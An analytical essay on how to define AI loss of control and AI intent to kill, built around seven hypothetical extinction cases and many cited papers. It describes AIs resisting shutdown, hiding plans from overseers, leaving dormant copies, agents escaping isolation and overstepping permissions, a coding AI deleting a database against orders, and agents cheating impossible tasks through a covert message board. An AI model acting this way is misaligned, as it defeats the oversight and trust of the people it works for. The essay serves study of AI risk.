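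*TASRA* defines most of its categories by what a technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions well, not by the AI's own motives. If the same well-meaning company built the AIs in cases 1, 2 and 3, all three failed to do what their creators intended, whether or not they wanted people dead. Critch and Russell would therefore have a reason to group these cases together, as MIRI does, while keeping the deliberate misuse of case 5 separate.

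Case 6 belongs in a category called diffusion of responsibility, which covers harm that no one is primarily responsible for. A small real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage.

In an imagined example called the "production web", companies automate their managers and then their engineers, and those that keep human workers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other. By the time people are certain that this economy is working against their survival, its facilities are too secure to shut down and too necessary for meeting basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. Asking what the AI intended would be little help here, because each company is pursuing some mixture of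 profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned by imitating human managers.

Critch and Russell conclude that auditing companies one at a time would not prevent this, and that regulators would have to monitor how AI systems interact worldwide. Because that recommendation is practical, the category is useful by their own standard. It depends on whether anyone is responsible, not on whether an AI aims to kill.

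### Danger from an AI that nobody lost control of

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) defends Achiam's superweapon example more fully. Michael Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it gives to whoever uses it, whether a person or an AI that has escaped control. He builds on Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which says there may be a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". An ASI that speeds up science might find in years a recipe that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found.

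Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI to design and help release a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Some real groups have had similar aims. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. A historian whom Nielsen quotes says police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that ASI would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

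An aligned AI could refuse to help, but Nielsen doubts that refusals would last. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model far more helpful in producing pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks alignment research makes ASI easier to sell and so speeds up its development, without making the world less vulnerable to what ASI discovers.

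Nielsen argues that people can reject the rogue AI scenario and still have good reason to fear extinction, though he doesn't claim that an AI won't go rogue. He thinks too many sceptics consider only that scenario, find it implausible and dismiss the whole subject. This supports counting the routes to extinction separately, since an argument against one doesn't refute the others. It also counts against treating deliberate killing by an AI as the central case. Mowshowitz said that he would happily accept the risk of a world where superweapons are possible but AI is under control, whereas Nielsen sees that world as the core of the problem.

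His argument fits some cases better than others. A reader of Nielsen's essay pointed out that AIs could kill everyone without a recipe for ruin. If ordinary robots ran enough of the world's infrastructure, they could agree to cut off people's basic needs. The reader noted that the vulnerable world hypothesis is about destruction with few resources, whereas these robots would already have most of the world's resources. In that scenario, as in cases 2 and 3, it matters a lot whether AIs do what people want.

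### Prevention, blame and hidden motives

The best reason to separate these disasters is that no single precaution would prevent them all. To stop the plague in case 5, laboratories could screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and police could watch the group that wants humanity to end. Neither would help in case 4, where someone should have tested the chemical before the plant opened. Critch and Tsimerman say that each of their categories needs different preventive measures, but they don't describe any, because doing so would raise political questions about who should have the power to prevent omnicide.

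Achiam's proposals show how the expected cause affects the remedy. In 2021 he wrote that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields, such as identifying hazards and making the analysis clear to others. In 2023 he called high-level strategies for detecting power-seeking useless compared with detailed safeguards for each field, such as limits on how much computing power an AI may allocate to itself. This advice is sensible for someone who expects accidents, but it isn't enough for someone who expects an AI to look for ways around every limit. Mowshowitz said ordinary safety practices were necessary but very much doubted they would be sufficient.

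Different people would also be responsible for each kind of disaster. Nobody could be held responsible after an extinction, so blame matters mainly beforehand, when governments assign duties, and after near misses. Suppose a chemical from an AI-run plant ruins the harvest in one country, and people stop it in time to prevent an extinction. If a user ordered the AI to do it, the police should look for the user. If it was a mistake, the company should explain why nobody tested the chemical, and the AI might help clean up. If the AI did it to kill people, it may well try again, and every other copy of it is suspect.

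This last possibility is a good reason to care about the AI's own intent, not just what its makers or users wanted. But an AI that knew about the damage and didn't care might also do it again. For the people deciding whether to leave it running, distinguishing indifference from a mistake could matter as much as distinguishing it from a wish to kill.

The most serious objection is that people may have no way to find out whether an AI killed deliberately. Suppose factories cover the farmland and people start to starve. An AI that doesn't care about them might cause this as a side effect, as in case 3, while an AI that regards them as a threat, as in case 2, might choose famine as the easiest way to remove it. Both would look the same from outside, and the AI's own explanation could be a lie. The rule of transferred intent makes the problem worse, because one deliberate killing among billions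 of deaths could change the category of the whole event. Human intentions are usually easier to establish. A murderer who asks an AI for a plague may leave a record of the request, and a company leaves contracts and emails. The objection is therefore much weaker against a taxonomy based on what people intended, such as *TASRA*, than against one that depends on an AI's motives.

Forecasters have the same difficulty before anything happens. Paul Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in November 2026 that there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance of AI misalignment making normal life impossible for them within a year. According to Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, he said this could be because they were dead or enslaved, or because of "collateral damage". He also called what was most likely to kill them an "AI accident".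 His figure doesn't show how likely he thinks it is that an AI kills people on purpose or, therefore, how far he disagrees with Achiam about that. To separate deliberate killing from collateral damage, Christiano would have to guess at the motives of AI systems that don't exist yet.

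## The view that the test is whether people could still direct or stop the AI

For many researchers, loss of control depends on whether people can still direct or stop the AI, not on its motive or the number of deaths. Similarly, a driver who skids on an empty road has lost control of the car even if nobody gets hurt, while a driver who runs someone over on purpose is still in control. On this view, people could lose control of an AI that does no harm, and an AI that killed everyone while following orders would not count as loss of control.

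On this view, what matters is whether an AI would stop if people told it to, which is easier to test than what it wants, although an AI might obey during a test and refuse later. People may fail to stop an AI because it resists, because they don't know that anything is wrong, or because they depend on it too much to switch it off. Published definitions differ over which of these count as loss of control.

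### Outside anyone's control

Much of the recent research starts from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. The first edition, in January 2025, defined loss of control as at least one general-purpose AI running outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition changed the last part to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

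Suppose an AI has copied itself onto servers around the world and can only be removed by shutting down the internet for a month. People have a clear path to regaining control, but it is a terrible one. The 2025 wording arguably excludes this case and the 2026 wording includes it. Now suppose an AI ignores its engineers for a week, and they have no idea what to do until someone finds a simple software fix. They have no clear path during that week, but regaining control never requires much effort or disruption. The newer definition depends less on what people know and more on how much effort or disruption the remedy requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older wording.

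Neither version includes a motive or a death toll. The 2026 report treats extinction as the worst outcome that some experts find plausible, not as part of the definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 wording and notes that even a permanent loss of control wouldn't always lead to extinction or catastrophe. But the word "anyone's" excludes some disasters. Case 5 doesn't qualify because an AI that follows a murderer's orders is under someone's control, at least while the murderer is alive and could stop it.

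The 2025 edition covered both active and passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that the passive form can come from trust in the AI or from pressure to keep up with competitors, and that the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The 2026 edition limits its loss-of-control chapter to the active form and discusses over-reliance on AI partly under "risks to human autonomy". The slow crowding-out in case 6 therefore fits the wording of the definition but falls outside the scope of the chapter where the definition appears.

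That chapter names three conditions for an active loss of control. The AI must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a "harmful propensity" to use that capability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The second condition is much broader than a wish to kill. An AI might resist shutdown to keep making paperclips, or because somebody designed it to resist.

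Control can also weaken gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on AI warning signs describes a severity scale based on people's ability to intervene. At Level 3 the situation is serious, but people can still change its course. At Level 4 that ability may be starting to break down, and the AI may already be hiding its actions and working against safety mechanisms.

### How severe and how lasting

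Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a common definition of loss of control and didn't find one. Some definitions required a superintelligence, while one by Stuart Russell required only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some were about control and others about oversight. They also differed on whether the loss had to be hard to reverse. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, for example, doesn't clearly require this. Other industries use the phrase differently. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity that someone has gained access to personal data.

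So Stix and colleagues turned from definitions to scenarios. They searched 130 works for passages that explained in detail how an AI could cause some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four leading definitions of loss of control, and 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The others included engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure and a large war.

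They then placed the 12 scenarios on a graph by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to keep the AI from doing further damage and to halt the damage it has already set in motion. Both scales run from 0 to 100 and rise with the logarithm of the economic cost, so that $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. A US government threshold for a national-level event, about $1.4 billion in today's money, scores 62. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion.

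This gave them three categories:

- Deviation covers events below the US threshold, which are easy to contain. In one real example, a coding AI deleted a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here, including one in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take it offline.
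- Strict loss of control covers events that are as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues would reserve the term "loss of control" for the second and third categories. They accept that a malfunction could cause either one even if researchers had solved alignment, so on their account loss of control doesn't require the AI to have a bad goal.

The graph is weaker evidence than it looks because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore falls on one diagonal line, and the graph can't show whether severity and persistence ever differ. They clearly can, since an AI that nobody could delete from the world's servers, but which did nothing else, would be very persistent and almost harmless. Such an AI has no obvious place among the three categories. Extinction may also be overrepresented because,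 as Stix and colleagues point out, it is easier to price than most disasters. And since they use extinction to define the Strict category, the death toll matters in their scheme in a way that it doesn't in the International AI Safety Report.

Other researchers set a much lower threshold. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that an agent (an AI that carries out tasks by itself) is out of control once it does something its operator has not authorised, the action has an effect in the outside world, and no safeguard prevents that effect. Planning something forbidden, or trying it and failing, isn't enough. They deliberately leave out the agent's intentions because an observer can check effects in a computer's records but not intentions. By this standard, deleting the database was a loss of control, whereas Stix and colleagues call it only a deviation.

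Ying and colleagues at the technology company Tencent were responding to a run of such incidents. By September 2026, agents in tests and in real use had got around the barriers meant to isolate them, reached resources they had no permission to use and interfered with outside systems. The researchers don't attribute this to hostility. In their simulations, the agents had legitimate tasks and a permitted way to finish them, but had sometimes lost the part of their instructions that set the limits. When that happened and a forbidden action was available, they overstepped in 62% of runs across ten kinds of work, compared with none when the limits were restored. An agent can evidently escape its operator's control, in this modest sense, while trying to do the job it was given.

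### Losing control when no AI gains it

All these definitions concern control over an AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think people really care about control over their own lives. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A goal that would come true whatever anyone did, such as the sun rising, doesn't count.

Control has four requirements on their account, which they illustrate with a truck driver. The driver must be able to choose a destination and change it if the road is closed. The driver must see what is ahead, decide what to do and act in time. The truck must be able to cope with the conditions. And when several people work together, as in a delivery company, their goals must be compatible enough that they don't undermine each other's efforts. If any of these requirements isn't met, the driver or the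 company has lost some control.

An AI can cause such a failure without gaining control of anything. If people flood the courts with fake evidence made by AI, judges may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI runs the courts. People might also keep control of their food supply and their safety without directly controlling every AI, as a shepherd controls a flock without controlling every sheep. Chin and colleagues therefore think one should always ask who has lost control, and of what.

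The drawback of their definition is its breadth. They acknowledge that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time and doesn't need advanced AI. If a volcano darkened the sky and ruined the world's harvests, people would lose control of their food supply as surely as in any of the test cases. The definition is good for describing what people would lose in a catastrophe, but it can't be used to show that an AI was out of control.

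### The seven cases

Three of these definitions give the following answers. "Strict" is the highest of the three categories from Apollo Research.

| Case | Is the AI outside anyone's control, at extreme cost or for good? | How severe and lasting is it? | Can people no longer set and reach their goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI wants humans gone | Yes, if it would have resisted or evaded a stop command | Strict | Yes |
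| 2. It removes a threat | Yes, on the same condition | Strict | Yes |
| 3. It foresees a famine and goes ahead | Yes, on the same condition | Strict | Yes |
| 4. It makes an unforeseen mistake | No, if it would have stopped when told | Strict | Yes |
| 5. It obeys a murderer | No, while the murderer can direct it | Probably none, since it follows its instructions | Yes for the victims, but not at first for the murderer |
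| 6. Many AIs crowd people out | Yes, by the wording | Not classified, because the study leaves out disempowerment | Yes |
| 7. AIs take power and people live on | Yes | Not classified, for the same reason | Yes for humanity, less clearly for individuals |

Only the first column separates the cases by the AI's relationship to the people around it. It treats cases 1, 2 and 3 alike, as MIRI does, but for a different reason. The AI would not have stopped in any of them, and an AI might refuse to stop whether it hated people, feared them or ignored them.

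Case 7 shows most clearly that people can lose control without anyone dying. No human can overrule the AIs, so people have lost control of them by almost any definition. It is harder to say whether people have lost control of their own lives. They may still choose their friends, their hobbies and what to plant in the garden. But if the AIs deliver food regardless of what anyone does, then by the rule about the sunrise, people don't control their food supply. Chin and colleagues cite Bales (2024), who distinguishes between AIs dominating people, making people less able to get what they want, and simply deciding humanity's future in its place. The last of these is possible even in a very comfortable world.

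### A stop command that nobody gave

Case 4 is the hardest for this view. Suppose the AI's new plant starts releasing its chemical in March. By the end of May, the soil contains enough of it to ruin the world's crops, which fail in June. The AI would have closed the plant on any day somebody asked. In June somebody does ask, and the AI closes it at once, but it is too late to save the crops.

By the International AI Safety Report's definition, people never lost control of this AI. It was misaligned, because it had goals that nobody gave it, but Uuk and colleagues point out that people can control a misaligned system if their safety measures are good enough. From June onwards, people have complete control of the AI and can easily keep it from doing more damage, but they cannot stop the famine already under way. The two parts of persistence in the Apollo study therefore give different results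 in this case.

Yet a working switch isn't always enough for control. If a driver falls asleep, the brakes and steering still work, but the driver isn't in control. Chin and colleagues would say this is because control requires sensing, deciding and acting, and the driver can't sense the road. Control also depends on timing. They give the example of a doctor who chooses the right antibiotic but gets it only after the infection has spread. In case 4, people sensed the problem too late and acted too late, so in this sense they had lost control by the end of May.

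But if ignorance were enough for a loss of control, every unforeseen industrial disaster would count as one. Companies used refrigerator chemicals for decades without knowing that they damaged the ozone layer, and few people would say that the companies' factories were out of control.

The answer should depend on why people didn't know about the danger. Suppose the AI opens one plant after inspectors have spent years studying the design, and they and the AI both miss the danger. That is an accident, and it would probably have happened under human managers too. Now suppose the AI opens 3,000 plants in a month, each making a new chemical, and the inspectors have time to visit ten. People could still have any plant closed, but the AI has moved too fast for anyone to know which ones to close. Gruetzemacher counts similar situations, in which groups of AI systems interact too fast for people to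 oversee them, as accidental loss of control. It seems right to count this version of case 4 as well, since the AI's way of working left people unable to use their switch.

Under Tencent's definition, the answer depends instead on whether the operator authorised the plant. If the operator never did, the AI was out of control on the day the plant opened, long before the harm. If the operator approved it, the AI stayed within its limits even though everyone died.

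### Whether extinction proves a loss of control

On a simple reading of this test, every extinction caused by AI would count as a loss of control, whatever the AI intended and however obedient it was. Dead people can't direct or stop anything, so if an AI kills everyone and keeps running, it is outside anyone's control, and nobody will ever regain it.

Some definitions could count everyone's death as loss of control. Stix and colleagues write that "no clear path to regaining control", read literally, could cover an outcome in which nobody is left to regain it. Chin and colleagues treat death as the most complete way of losing control because a truck driver who dies in a crash, for example, can no longer set any goals.

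As a test, however, the shortcut includes too much. If an asteroid killed everyone and a warehouse robot went on moving boxes, the robot would be outside anyone's control, but nobody would blame the extinction on that. Case 5 would also change from misuse to loss of control when the murderer died of the plague, although the AI had done nothing new. The shortcut can also exclude too much. If people in case 4 switched off the AI in June and starved over the winter, no AI would be running when the last of them died, so the event would not count as loss of control, though it would have counted if they had left the AI on.

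The mistake is to ignore the order of events. If people lose control only because they have died, that loss can't explain their deaths. Whether a loss of control caused the deaths depends on whether people could have stopped the AI at the last moment when stopping it would have saved them. In the simple version of case 4, they could have, so they lost control only by dying. In case 3, the AI won't accept even a short delay to prevent the famine. If nobody could force it to stop, people starved because they had lost control while they were still alive.

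Case 2 still counts as loss of control on this approach, even though the AI kills people precisely because they can still shut it down. They have some control over it the day before the attack, but once the attack starts, they try to halt it and can't. Almost everyone is still alive at that point, so the loss of control comes before nearly all the deaths, though perhaps by only hours.

In case 1 there might not be even a few hours. The AI could prepare its disease in secret while obeying every order it receives, and its engineers could have shut it down at any moment until the release. As in case 4, they would have had a switch they didn't use, but in case 1 the AI made sure they saw no reason to use it. The 2026 report lists deception and evading oversight among the abilities that could let an AI undermine human control, so an AI that hides its plans is already undermining it.

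An AI can thus leave people with a working off switch and still make it useless, either by deceiving them or by acting too fast for them to follow. In both cases, nobody stopped the AI because of how it acted. Applying this test doesn't require knowing whether the AI wanted people dead, but it does require knowing how the AI would have responded to a stop command and whether it was hiding something, which may be almost as hard to establish after a catastrophe.

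### Systems that people could switch off one at a time

Case 6 resembles what Jan Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment in 2025. In Chin and colleagues' summary, incentives could cause the economy, culture and governments to each drift away from what people want, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". None of the AIs has to deceive anyone or resist an order.

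Suppose competition has automated most companies, as in Critch and Russell's production web. The government now gets most of its taxes from those companies, so it depends less on its citizens' work and has less reason to listen to them. At each step somebody could refuse, but would be worse off for it. The owner of any one company could switch off its AI, but a competitor would then take over its customers and its land.

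So people can stop each AI but not the process. Gruetzemacher counts this as accidental loss of control, and mentions people who have become too dependent on AI or can't collectively decide to shut it off. The *Singapore Consensus* also allows for AI systems that slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. This case would also fit the 2026 report's phrase "extremely costly", because if AIs grow the food, switching them all off could cause a famine.

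The early stages of case 6 can fairly be compared to burning coal, which people find just as hard to stop, though nobody says that coal has escaped human control. At that point people still make the decisions and merely fail to agree. The comparison fails later, when AI systems make the decisions that any agreement would have to change. One way to draw the line is to ask whether the AI-run companies and governments would carry on even if nearly everyone wanted to stop. If so, people have lost control of them; otherwise, humanity has a problem of cooperation.

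Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it can be hard to identify when people lose control, especially in advance. In case 6, people might lose control decades before anyone starves.

### Where motive comes back

Researchers who define loss of control by what people can do often still refer to intentions when they describe how it might happen, and they don't all mean the same intentions. Uuk and colleagues define it as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI's behaviour, but they limit their study to "unintentional" active loss of control. They explain in a footnote that "unintentional" means no human intended it, and that the word doesn't refer to the AI's intentions.

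An AI that deliberately kills everyone to avoid being shut down, as in case 2, is therefore an unintentional loss of control in their terms. Critch and Tsimerman would call it intentional omnicide, and Gruetzemacher would call it adversarial, because the AI intentionally undermines human control. All three descriptions are correct, but a reader who compared a forecast of "unintentional" disasters with one of "intentional" disasters might be comparing two estimates of the same thing.

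Uuk and colleagues study only AIs that seek power, because an AI that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. But they say people could also lose control of an AI that isn't seeking power or pursuing any goal, so they treat power-seeking as one way to lose control and not as part of the definition.

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues give motive a larger role. They score AI models on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the three scores. A model with scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would get 0.2 overall. A model with a motive score of zero would get zero overall, however capable and evasive it was.

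This is consistent with the view that motive doesn't matter, because by "motive" Huang and colleagues mean only a tendency to pursue objectives that differ from what humans intended. It includes exploring beyond the assigned task and flattering users, neither of which has much to do with wanting people dead. The score also predicts loss of control rather than defining it. Doctors ask about smoking when they estimate someone's risk of lung cancer, but a tumour in a non-smoker is still lung cancer. Huang and colleagues define loss of control itself in terms of AI systems that operate outside effective control and are very difficult or impossible to bring back under it.

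A low score of this kind doesn't mean that extinction is unlikely, because the score will miss some disasters. The AI in case 5 does what its user intends, so it could score close to zero on motive and still spread the plague. The AIs in case 6 are each doing their jobs and have no need to evade anyone, so they could also score low.

Gruetzemacher argues, more practically, that an AI's aims matter because they affect how people should respond. If many trading or power-management systems have fallen into a destructive pattern by accident, automatic circuit breakers can end it by cutting the links between them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. An adversarial AI, however, would adapt. It might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines and start again when people relaxed, so he recommends a planned series of escalating measures, up to shutting down power supplies.

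That choice depends on whether the AI would resist being stopped, not on its attitude to human deaths. The AI in case 3 doesn't want anyone to die, but it might fight hard to keep its factories running, and a circuit breaker it could bypass would be useless against it. The AI in case 4 would accept the first order to stop. A response team would need to know which of the two it was facing, and it could learn more from how the AI reacted to an order to stop than from whether the AI had meant to kill.

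## What it would mean for an AI to intend the deaths

Anyone who wants to count deliberate killings separately needs a way to recognise them. A detective can assume that a human suspect has wants and ask what they are, but people disagree about whether an AI wants anything at all.

### Whether an AI can want anything

In a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, Timothy Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it wasn't clear AI had any. He now describes his old objections as "layer-1" arguments, the kind that come to mind first and that people who know the subject answered long ago.

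By October 2026 Gowers put the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%". Cheung explains in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* that this estimate depends on Gowers's definition of a want, which is "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" rather than a felt urge. The aims come from training. Cheung compares this to saying that a cat wants to come in because it is scratching at the door, without asking what the cat feels.

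Gowers thinks that incidents such as the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prove that AI can have wants of the kind people were worried about. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. One noticed that it could leave messages for the others in a shared software cache. This grew into a message board, and about 1,200 agents ended up on it.

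Others object to this way of talking. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a crafty, sentient AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, complains that OpenAI encouraged people to see the Hugging Face agents as characters who had "gone rogue". Dooms points out that a language model only generates text and needs extra software to run the programs it writes.

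Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, takes a position in between. He argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that for now those purposes come from outside, whereas living things have their own. He sees "tiny hints" that AI could develop towards having its own purposes.

These objections matter a great deal for whether an AI could deserve blame or protection, but less for whether it kills on purpose. A guided missile has no feelings and its purpose comes from whoever fired it, yet we can clearly distinguish the building it steers towards from the windows it breaks across the street.

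But Gowers's definition doesn't settle which deaths an AI aims at. The factory AIs in cases 2 and 3 both want to keep producing. In Cheung's summary, Gowers gets the probability of doom by multiplying three others: that AI has wants, that it wants to kill us if it has wants, and that it can kill us if it wants to. The AI in case 3 has wants and can kill everyone, but it doesn't want to, so the calculation, read strictly, leaves out the famine it causes.

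### Bentham's hunter and Anscombe's pump

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished direct from oblique intention in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A result is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped move the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person saw that it was likely but wasn't acting to bring it about. Bentham also divided direct intention according to whether the person wanted the result for itself or as a means to something else.

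He illustrated this with the story that Walter Tyrrel shot King William II of England on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never imagined that the king was in danger, the death was unintentional, like the deaths in case 4. If he aimed at a stag but realized he was just as likely to hit the king, the death was obliquely intentional, which is close to case 3. If he shot the king in order to rob the body, the death was a means, as in case 2. If he killed him out of pure hatred, the death was an end, as in case 1.

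In Bentham's vocabulary, case 3 is a kind of intentional killing. Elizabeth Anscombe thought this used the word "intentional" too broadly. In a 1958 paper she criticised an earlier philosopher, Henry Sidgwick, for treating every foreseen consequence of an action as intended. Her own account, in *Intention* (1957), starts from the question "Why?", used to ask for a person's reasons.

Anscombe's example is a man pumping poisoned water into the tank of a house. If asked why he is moving his arm, he would say he is working the pump. If asked why he is working the pump, he would say he is filling the tank. If he is filling the tank to poison the people in the house, he intends to poison them. If he knows about the poison but is only doing his usual job for his usual pay, the poisoning doesn't appear in any of his answers. She did not think he could choose between these intentions by telling himself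 a convenient story about what he was doing.

One can also ask "Why?" about an AI's plans. The AI in case 2 releases a disease so that people will die and be unable to shut it down. The AI in case 3 covers the farmland so that it can build more factories, and the deaths are not among its reasons. But an AI's answer, too, may be a convenient story rather than its real reason.

Many philosophers give the distinction moral weight through the doctrine of double effect, which they trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to a footnote in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), the doctrine permits an action if the agent intends its good effects, doesn't intend its bad effects either as an end or as a means, and does more good than harm. It may therefore justify a pilot who bombs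 a weapons factory knowing that some people living nearby will die, but not one who bombs those people to spread terror.

The doctrine doesn't excuse case 3. The AI doesn't intend the deaths in Anscombe's sense, but more factories can't outweigh the death of everyone on Earth. Someone can accept that the famine was a side effect and still think it was as bad as murder.

### Virtual certainty

Criminal courts have had to decide how to treat people who knowingly cause deaths while pursuing another goal. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would be glad if the passengers survived, but he knows they won't.

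The leading English case is that of Stephen Woollin, who threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface and killed him. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intent if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. In 1998 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that this standard was too low and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. It held that if a defendant wasn't trying to kill or seriously injure anyone, a jury may find intent only if death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from his actions and he knew it. Later judges have read this as allowing a jury to find intent without requiring it to.

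American lawyers often reach a similar result with two words instead of one. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for state laws, distinguishes killing "purposely" from killing "knowingly" (being aware that death is practically certain), but counts both as murder.

An AI can't stand trial, but if the rule were applied to one, whether it intended the deaths would depend largely on its forecast. If the AI in case 3 put the chance of a fatal famine at 99.9%, an English jury could find that a person in its position intended the deaths. If it put the chance at 60%, the jury could not, and a lawyer would call the killing reckless. A factory AI that never made a forecast would also fall outside the rule, which requires knowing that the deaths are coming. A rule like this could give a careless AI, or its designers, a reason not to forecast the harm it might cause.

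### A test with numbers

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turned the idea of a reason for acting into a calculation. They assume that an agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value for it. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen differently had its plan not affected that outcome.

We apply the test by imagining that the outcome also happens under a plan the agent rejected. If the rejected plan would then be at least as good as the chosen one, the outcome was the reason for the choice.

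Suppose that running its factories is worth 100 to the AI in case 2. If it releases the disease, nobody is left to shut it down, but making the disease uses resources worth 5, so attacking is worth 95. If it leaves people alone, there is a 40% chance that they shut it down and it gets nothing, so leaving them alone is worth 60. The AI therefore attacks. Now suppose that everyone is going to die whatever it does. Leaving people alone is then worth 100, because nobody will be left to shut it down and it doesn't have to make the disease. The AI no longer has any reason to attack, so in the original case it intended the deaths.

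In case 3, suppose that nobody can shut the AI down. Expanding at once is worth 100 to the AI and starves everyone. Waiting until people have another source of food is worth 99, because of the delay, so the AI expands. It would also expand if everyone were going to die whatever it did, because waiting would still be worth only 99. The deaths didn't affect its choice, so by this test it didn't intend them.

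| | Value of the plan that kills | Value of the other plan | Value of the other plan if everyone dies anyway | Does the AI intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2 | 95 | 60 | 100 | Yes |
| Case 3 | 100 | 99 | 99 | No |

We get the same answers by asking what the AI would do if its plan killed nobody. In case 2, it would leave people alone, because that is worth 60 and an attack that everyone survived would be worth only 55. In case 3, it would still expand, because expanding would still be worth 100.

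The simple test fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch and gains equally from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. When the test is applied to each death separately, neither seems intended. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would leave him no reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths, so both count as intended.

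Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, fix a different problem with the older definition, which allows an agent to intend something it has no power over. Their example is a video app that tries to maximise viewing time. The best outcome for the app is a user falling asleep with a video running, which it can't bring about. The older definition implies that the app intends people to watch only when they fall asleep. The new definition requires that the agent's own decision cause the outcome, as far as the agent understands the world, so an AI that merely benefited from a natural plague would not have intended the deaths.

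They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to something it values. In case 2 the path runs from the disease, through the deaths and the end of the threat, to the factories. In case 3 the path runs straight from the farmland to the factories, and the deaths are on a side branch that leads to nothing the AI values.

Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out what lawyers call indirect or oblique intent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. By their definition, Bob didn't intend to destroy the car, and the man who bombs the plane didn't intend to kill the passengers, although a court could convict him of murder. The formal test and the criminal law therefore lead to different answers about case 3, at least if the AI was nearly certain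 of the famine.

### Taking people apart without meaning to kill them

In the calculation for case 2, "everyone dies" is a single event that also ends the threat to the AI. But the AI only needs people to be unable to shut it down, which doesn't strictly require their deaths. If we model being disabled and being dead as separate results of the disease, and only the disabling protects the AI, then the AI intends to disable people and their deaths are a side effect, even though the disease, the AI and the number of dead are the same as before.

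Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner met this difficulty in a well-known puzzle. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who diverts it intends the man's death if being hit and dying are a single variable in the model, but intends only that he be hit if they are separate variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him, and they accept that intention is "very much model dependent".

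That suggestion works badly for a superintelligence. It could think of many ways to disable people without killing them, so fewer of a more capable AI's killings would count as intentional.

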